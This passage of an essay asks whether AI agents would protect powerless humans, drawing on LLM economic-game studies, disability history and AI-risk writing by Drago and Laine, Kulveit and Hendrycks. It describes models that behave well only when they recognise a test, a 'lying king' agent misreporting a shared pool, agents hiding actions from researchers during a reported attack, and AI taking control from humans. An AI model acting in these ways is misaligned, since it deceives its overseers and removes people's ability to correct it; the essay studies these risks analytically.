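Comparisons with humans fit this reading. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families all gave more than humans in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than humans in the ultimatum game. A model that always offered about half would produce roughly this result. It would look unusually kind to powerless recipients only because humans give them less, since its own offers would not depend on the recipient's power.

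Some models do not seem to take power into account, even when doing so would get them a better deal. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate a sale priced at around $230,000, and varied each side's time pressure and its best alternative if the talks failed. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models generally conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. A model like this will not exploit a helpless opponent, but only because it bargains badly, so its restraint could disappear as models improve. All the models in these experiments are already well behind the best systems of late 2026.

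### Imitation, testing and the missing cost

A person who gives away five dollars in a dictator game has five dollars less to spend, but a language model loses nothing because it has no use for the money. The model's answer is therefore more like a statement about what a decent person would do than a sacrifice, unless its developers have trained it to pursue a high score.

Models' training text also includes thousands of accounts of decent and fair behavior, and very likely many descriptions of the dictator game itself. There is good evidence that models pick up human social habits from this text. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave models high-status and low-status roles. The high-status speakers were more persuasive, and the low-status ones complied more often with harmful requests, much as people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026)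 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more in the dictator game after researchers induced sadness, as humans do. Models without this step were less consistent.

A habit learned by imitation can still be reliable, and people acquire much of their own morality this way. But human text contains both kindness and contempt toward the weak, so a model trained on it may show kindness in one setting and contempt in another. Zhang and colleagues changed a model's response by changing one word in their prompt.

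A model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. In the usual prompt, it has a few dollars and may give any whole number of them to another player, a situation that rarely arises outside economics experiments. If developers have rewarded a model for behaving well in tests, it may give half here but act differently when it allocates a company's computing budget. A short game cannot distinguish a kind model from one that shares only because it recognises the test, since both would give half.

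### Kings and peasants

Models are less able to rely on memorized answers in longer simulations. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had groups of four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, every agent could take up to $30, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost. In three of the four versions, one agent had more power than the others.

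| Version | Power of the strongest agent | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | None | 90% | 11.5 |
| Boss | Moves last, after seeing what the others took | 47% | 8.2 |
| King | Moves last and can take everything left | 23% | 4.5 |
| Lying king | As above, and can misreport the size of the pool | 13% | 3.8 |

These are averages over six of the eleven models Borah tested, with five runs of each version per model, and the models differed greatly. With a king, groups of GPT-4o agents survived every run, while groups of GPT-5 agents survived none. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took 96 percent of what the others had left, and the pool lasted one round.

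Most of the kings harmed themselves as well as the peasants. An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. A king who seized all $120 at the start would get 40 and end the game. If nobody took anything, the king would get 30 in every round, or 360 in total. Most of these collapses therefore look like poor planning, and we can learn little from them about how a far-sighted king would treat peasants.

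The kings that planned ahead are more informative. Borah charts one successful run each for GPT-4o and o3, the two best performers under a king. In both runs, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. A king who takes everything in that round gains a twelfth of the remaining pool, while each peasant loses a quarter of it. These kings apparently protected the pool for as long as it was useful to them, as the leverage account predicts. Two runs are weak evidence, though, and human players often turn selfish in the last round too.

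Borah's peasants are also far from powerless. They move first, and the three of them can take $90 of the $120 before the king's turn. A peasant who resents the king's behaviour in one round can take more in the next.

Groups of agents can also develop norms of giving. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents take turns donating to one another, with every gift worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. Agents could see how a partner had behaved before. After each generation, the richer half survived and new agents learned from their strategies. Giving increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not among those running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. So generosity can last under competition, at least when agents reward one another for it. But every agent in this game could give something. An agent that never could give couldn't earn a good reputation, and the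 survivors would have no obvious reason to keep supporting it.

### A test with a powerless recipient

None of these experiments on models lowers a recipient's power step by step to nothing, as Handgraaf and colleagues did with people. A better experiment could work as follows:

1. A group of agents does a long piece of ordinary work, such as maintaining software, and shares a limited budget of computing time. Each agent has its own tasks and a score that depends on finishing them, so giving time away has a real cost.
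2. One further agent needs some of that time to finish its own task. In some runs it can block the others' work, in some it can only delay them slightly, and in some it can do nothing to them and has nothing to offer.
3. In a control condition, the request comes from a closed account that cannot use the time.
4. The instructions do not mention games, fairness or experiments, and the researchers check whether the agents' written reasoning shows any suspicion of a test.
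5. In half the runs, the researchers replace the lowest-scoring agents after each round with copies of the highest-scoring ones.

If leverage explains the agents' behaviour, the dependent agent's share should fall as its power falls and end near zero. If the agents are repeating the rule of equal shares, its share should stay level, and the closed account should get an equal share too. If its share falls and then rises, and the closed account gets nothing, the results would match the pattern that Handgraaf and colleagues found in people. The runs with replacement would show whether that pattern lasts when the agents that give least leave the most copies.

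## What carries over to societies of AI agents

Several writers on AI expect people to lose most of their protection once machines can do their work. In a society run by AI agents much more capable than any human, adults would have about as much power as small children have now. They could ask for things, but would have nothing to offer in return and no way to punish a refusal.

### Why pessimists expect protection to end

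In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states, companies and other large organisations care about ordinary people for only two reasons. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that lives off income tax has good reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but nobody with money will gain by paying for one.

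Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people because the state's income does not depend on their work. They expect the AI version to be worse, since oil can run out and people are still needed to extract it. In his own essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expected the result to be locked in between one and five years after such AI became widely available.

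*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) similarly argues that institutions stay roughly in line with people's wishes because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd from their own population, and automating the police would remove that check. People could lose this influence without any AI plotting against them, because each company or ministry only has to replace its staff with something cheaper.

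The third argument is about the AIs themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects companies to copy whichever agents perform best. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and be copied more. Agents might well learn to cooperate with each other, but Hendrycks thinks they would cooperate with humans only as long as humans had something to offer. A group of AIs that supported humans would also tend to lose to a group that did not.

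In Drago and Laine's account, the machines' owners are human, at least for a while. They were once children, they have relatives, and they can become disabled, so most of what motivated powerful people in the past could still motivate them. None of this is true of the AIs in Hendrycks's account.

### Children and disabled people as counterexamples

The claim that the powerful care about people for only two reasons is false if taken literally. American school districts have to teach children with profound disabilities, even those who will never earn a wage or vote. Being useful has not reliably protected people either. Slaves and pauper apprentices produced a great deal for the men who controlled them, and American children gained protection as they stopped earning.

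Drago and Laine allow for exceptions in a later essay of The Intelligence Curse, where they write that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia and that incentives win only in the long run. But inertia would explain why protections wear away slowly, not why those for severely disabled people grew for most of the past seventy years.

A better reply for the pessimists is that these groups were protected by able humans who had leverage of their own. Child deaths fell when mothers got the vote. Parents sued Pennsylvania over their children's schooling. Bishop Galen could denounce the killing of asylum patients because Goebbels was afraid to hang him. If no human had any leverage, no one could protect the others in these ways, and everyone would be in the position of a Willowbrook resident whose family had lost touch.

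This reply is right that somebody with power has to act, but it doesn't explain why the proxies acted, and in many of these cases they had little to gain. An AI agent could in principle also be a proxy. So the human record leaves open whether any powerful AI agents would care about humans, and whether those that did would stay powerful.

### Welfare for people who do not work

Another reply to the pessimists is that rich states already support millions of people who do not work, and some do so with money that no worker earned. Norway's oil fund, for example, is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and the country supports disabled people who will never pay tax. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, but stress that it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after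 discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway therefore shows that a state can keep looking after people once it needs their work less. But Norwegians still vote, so their case is not evidence that a state can do this once people have lost all power.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer comparison, since neither was a democracy and each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Rulers in both countries had about the same financial need for healthy citizens, so that need can't explain the difference. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Omani babies benefited from a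 threat that only adults could make, much as the broad leverage account predicts.

Drago and Laine do not expect revolt to work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They also point out that a regime that has bought off its people can return to repression later, which is the same problem that one-off payments have in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Kulveit and colleagues have a different objection to welfare as a solution. A state that taxed AI companies and gave the money to everybody else would have leverage over its citizens, because they would depend on its payments and it would no longer need their taxes. Someone who lives entirely on disability benefits is already in this position. They are still far from helpless, but only because other people who vote and pay taxes object when the government goes too far.

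### Causes of protection among AI agents

Kinship is the easiest cause to rule out. An AI agent shares no genes with humans, so under Hamilton's rule kinship gives it no reason to help them, however small the sacrifice. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and kinship has done little to protect cows. But copies of one model would be fully related to each other, so selection could make them devoted to their own kind.

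People have often cared for others more than kinship would justify, as they did for the paralysed man at Man Bac. An agent that had learned to care from human examples might do the same. But the human urge to nurture persists, even though it is sometimes misdirected, because it usually keeps the carer's own children alive. Caring for humans would not help an AI agent in this way, so if some copies lost that care, natural selection would not restore it.

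AI agents have also never been children. This may matter less than it seems, because even among humans, having been a child gives no selfish reason to protect children. Preston noticed that adults do not vote on behalf of a childhood that is over. A past childhood may still create sympathy or a sense of debt. AI agents could feel indebted to the people who built them and wrote what they learned from, and Gauthier accepted a similar debt towards the old. However, a selfish agent honours an old debt only if somebody will hold it responsible for failing to, and it would not owe this debt to people born in 2100, who will have had no part in making it.

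The risk of becoming disabled has a parallel among AI agents, but it may not lead them to protect humans. An AI agent has good reason to expect that a better model will soon make it obsolete, so it might support a rule that the strong must look after those they have overtaken, just as a healthy worker supports disability insurance. This is probably the best self-interested argument for protecting humans. However, Eriksson found that self-interested people in Vanderschraaf's theory could leave out those disabled from birth, and AI agents could leave out humans in the same way. No AI agent will ever turn into a human, so the agents could protect obsolete AIs and nobody else. Hendrycks makes this point about Rawls, observing that people who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow.

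AI agents could also tell a human from an old AI model extremely easily. Early humans may have helped everyone because sorting the needy was too much trouble, but that reason would not apply to AI agents.

Many of the American politicians who promoted disability rights had a disabled relative or colleague. The closest equivalent among AI agents is one that works for a single person, knows that person well and speaks for their interests. If every human had such an agent, and the agents had real influence, everyone would have a proxy. An agent might generalise from its client's case, as Humphrey went from his granddaughter's case to a general law. Or it might just get the best deal for its client, which would leave people with a weak agent, or none, badly off.

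The comparison favours humans most on cost. Supporting a severely disabled adult for life is a burden for a family or a town, whereas a very productive AI economy could feed and house everyone with a tiny part of its output. But countries have withdrawn protection they could afford, as Germany did in 1939 and the United States in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues add that humans and AIs would compete for land, energy and raw materials. A field that feeds a village might earn far more as the site of a data centre, and the village could not outbid the centre's owner.

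Moral argument might persuade AI agents, who will presumably be good at following arguments. Hendrycks thinks we could rely on this only if three things are true:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know what is right will do it, even when they have other goals.

Philosophers disagree about the first. As for the second, an AI that tried to maximize pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant would treat every reasoning being as an end, which would probably stop it from killing most people but would not oblige it to give them good lives. This principle would also do little for infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities, whom Kant's theory has always had trouble covering.

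Human history bears mainly on the third condition. Altenstein tried for years to restrict child labour for moral reasons, but other ministers who heard the same reasons blocked him. Eugenicists also made moral arguments and persuaded eight of nine Supreme Court justices. Moral arguments seem to work best on people who already care somewhat and have not yet noticed whom they are leaving out.

Laws can outlast the people who sponsored them. Section 504 began as a few words that hardly anyone in Congress noticed, and it still protects disabled pupils more than fifty years later. But someone has to enforce such laws, and German prosecutors did not enforce the law against murder when asylum patients were killed. If AI systems come to write, interpret and apply the law, Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become harder for humans to follow or use. An AI inspector could in theory be much more reliable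 than the two part-time visitors who were supposed to inspect each district's mills after 1802, but that depends on what its designers trained it to do and whether a more powerful agent can switch it off.

So most of the causes that rest on biology or shared risk would be missing from a society of AI agents. Protecting weaker agents would probably still take few resources, and argument and law might work if some agents already cared about the weaker ones.

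### What training could supply

Unlike evolution, developers can choose a motive for its own sake. They can try to train an AI to care about humans without giving it a childhood or a family. If that works, training replaces both kinship and sympathy, and it hardly matters that the AI lacks the biology behind them.

It may not work easily. Small changes in wording can turn a generous language model into a selfish one. Human writing includes the *Eugenics Catechism* as well as the Declaration of the Rights of the Child, so copying humanity is not enough. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a similar point in May 2026 when he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

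Hendrycks suggests training an AI to simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarianism had 40 percent of the seats and Kant's theory and virtue ethics had 30 percent each, the delegates would have to bargain. The utilitarians might agree not to replace humans, on condition that humans had very good lives, and the Kantians would lose nothing by accepting. Humans would do better under this deal than under either theory alone. The idea is appealing, but as in all bargains among proxies, humans get only what the delegates happen to want for them.

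Later changes can undo even good training. Users adapt agents to their own purposes, and agents may come to design their successors. Hendrycks imagines many generations of AI passing within minutes. He also worries that agents able to edit their own values might start to value nothing except spreading, because any other value would slow them down. This is the most speculative part of his argument, since an agent that cares about something has a reason not to edit that value away. But only a few agents would have to remove their other values for the problem he describes to arise.

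### Competition between AI groups

How much this matters depends on how much of their output AI agents use to protect humans. Suppose one group of agents, the carers, spends a share *s* of its output on protecting humans and reinvests the rest, while a second group reinvests everything. If each unit reinvested adds *r* to the next year's output, the carers' output grows each year by a factor of 1 + *r*(1 − *s*) and the other group's by 1 + *r*.

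If *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, the carers grow by 45 percent a year and the others by 50 percent. If the carers start with 90 percent of all output, they are nine times as large as the other group at first and 9 × (1.45/1.5)*ᵗ* times as large after *t* years. The two groups are equal after about 65 years, and from then on the carers are the smaller group.

The result is very different if protection takes 1 percent of the carers' output, or an amount that stays fixed as the economy grows. The last column below shows the result if protecting humans always takes 9 units, a tenth of what the carers produce at the start.

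| Years | Carers' share of all output if protection takes 10 percent of theirs | If it takes 1 percent | If it always takes 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 89% | 89% |
| 50 | 62% | 88% | 89% |
| 100 | 23% | 87% | 89% |
| 200 | 1% | 82% | 89% |

If the carers spend a fixed amount, they fall slightly behind at first and then keep pace, because 9 units soon become a trivial part of what they produce. The pessimists' case therefore holds only if the cost of protecting humans keeps growing along with the economy. The cost of food and medicine for eight billion people would not grow that way. The cost of land and energy might, if AI agents bid up their price, and so might the cost of any promise that humans will share in the new wealth.

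A shrinking share does not by itself harm humans. In the 10 percent case, the carers would spend about 1,700 times as much on humans in year 20 as at the start. The danger is that the other group eventually becomes strong enough to take what the humans have or change the rules that protect them. Faster growth would bring that moment closer. If output could double every month, the carers would lose their majority in under four years.

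The carers could avoid this by requiring the other group to contribute the same 10 percent, so that both grow at the same rate. American reformers sought the same solution when they asked Congress for a federal child labour law. The requirement is easiest to impose at the beginning, while the carers have 90 percent of the output and presumably most of the power. If they wait until the 10 percent becomes a burden, they may no longer be able to impose it.

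The calculation leaves out any benefit from protecting humans and assumes that faster growth always leads to power. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that states must adopt whatever social structures let them compete, even when these make people worse off. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron weapons were cheap enough to equip whole armies, and inequality fell.

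Countries that support disabled people have competed well for a century and are among the richest in the world, although Buchanan and Powell thought a nation could raise its productivity by abandoning disabled people. The support takes a fairly small part of national income, and countries rarely disappear because a rival grows slightly faster. If AI groups compete as slowly as countries do, they should be able to remain kind for a very long time, but Hendrycks expects them to compete faster, more like bacteria.

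### Hinton's proposal

Hinton wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that a baby's control over its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He thought that most AIs with this instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want humans to die. The argument has some merit, because a mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him.

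Starting with "most" is not enough, because in the calculation above the carers begin with nine-tenths of everything and can still end up with almost nothing.

Real mothers are also less dependable than the proposal needs. Some have killed newborns they could not cope with, and most of the parents and guardians who answered Meltzer's survey said they would accept a painless death for their disabled child. A baby's cry controls only someone who already wants the crying to stop for the baby's sake. Mothers put their own children first, so a maternal AI would have to feel toward eight billion strangers what a mother feels toward her own child.

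Another Fortune article describes the proposal as an appeal to ideals of traditional femininity. That complaint is fair, and it also matters in practice. If Clarke is right, human infants survived because grandmothers, fathers, older children and neighbours all helped. A child is safer with many carers who watch one another than with a single devoted mother, because if she changes, the child has nobody else to turn to.

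The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise in a reply that Lichtenberg quotes, arguing that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the words of real beings, and are not beings themselves. He may be right about what models experience, but people need protection from what AIs do. A machine that reliably fed everyone would be fine even if it felt nothing. His point matters more as a warning that a model may talk like a loving mother while its behaviour depends on something else.

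Hinton was not optimistic in 2026. In May he said that companies racing to build the most capable AI would probably produce beings that are not nice to us, and that nobody was putting much effort into making them care. In September, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that current systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given. His example was a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents told to exploit a software flaw worked together and hid what they were doing from researchers.

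In October, Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). Later that month, at a science festival in Tenerife, he asked whether a disposition to protect people could last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In 2025 he had seemed fairly confident that it would. He still thinks developers should try to build in such a disposition, and told an interviewer that "we're toast" if they fail.

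### Protection without a say

Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). He means this as a reassurance, since nobody could order such an AI to stop caring. But if the proposal worked, people also could not dismiss an AI carer that was doing badly. In September he told the *Atlantic*, in the interview that Ma describes, that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from humans simply because that is how to get things done.

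Humans could then be wards, safe and well fed, while AIs made the important decisions. This would count as moral inclusion only if the AIs protected humans for the humans' own sake. A farmer who feeds his cattle well so that they sell for more does not include them morally. Kulveit and colleagues use cattle as a comparison for people who are housed and fed by an economy they neither understand nor influence.

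Children have received basic protection largely without having votes, but how much governments spend on them has depended a good deal more on votes. Humans under AI rule might likewise be fairly safe from being killed but much less sure of getting land, energy or a share of new wealth. Without some way to compel good treatment, such as an independent agent that could take their complaints to court, their safety would depend on the AIs' goodwill.

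Unlike infants, adults can say what they want and explain why. A carer does not wrong a newborn by deciding on surgery without asking, because the newborn has no opinion about it. But an AI that ignored a woman's opinion about where she should live would harm her interest in deciding for herself, even if it chose a better house than she would have. For most people, being able to make such decisions is part of a good life, so an AI that cared about them would have to let them make some bad ones. Guardianship creates the same problem for disabled adults, but with AI every human would face it.

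Wards of a kind AI would also have a more cautious reason to want a say. They might receive more than they could have won by bargaining, like the powerless recipients in the experiments by Handgraaf and colleagues, but they would have no remedy if the AI, or whatever replaced it, stopped being kind.
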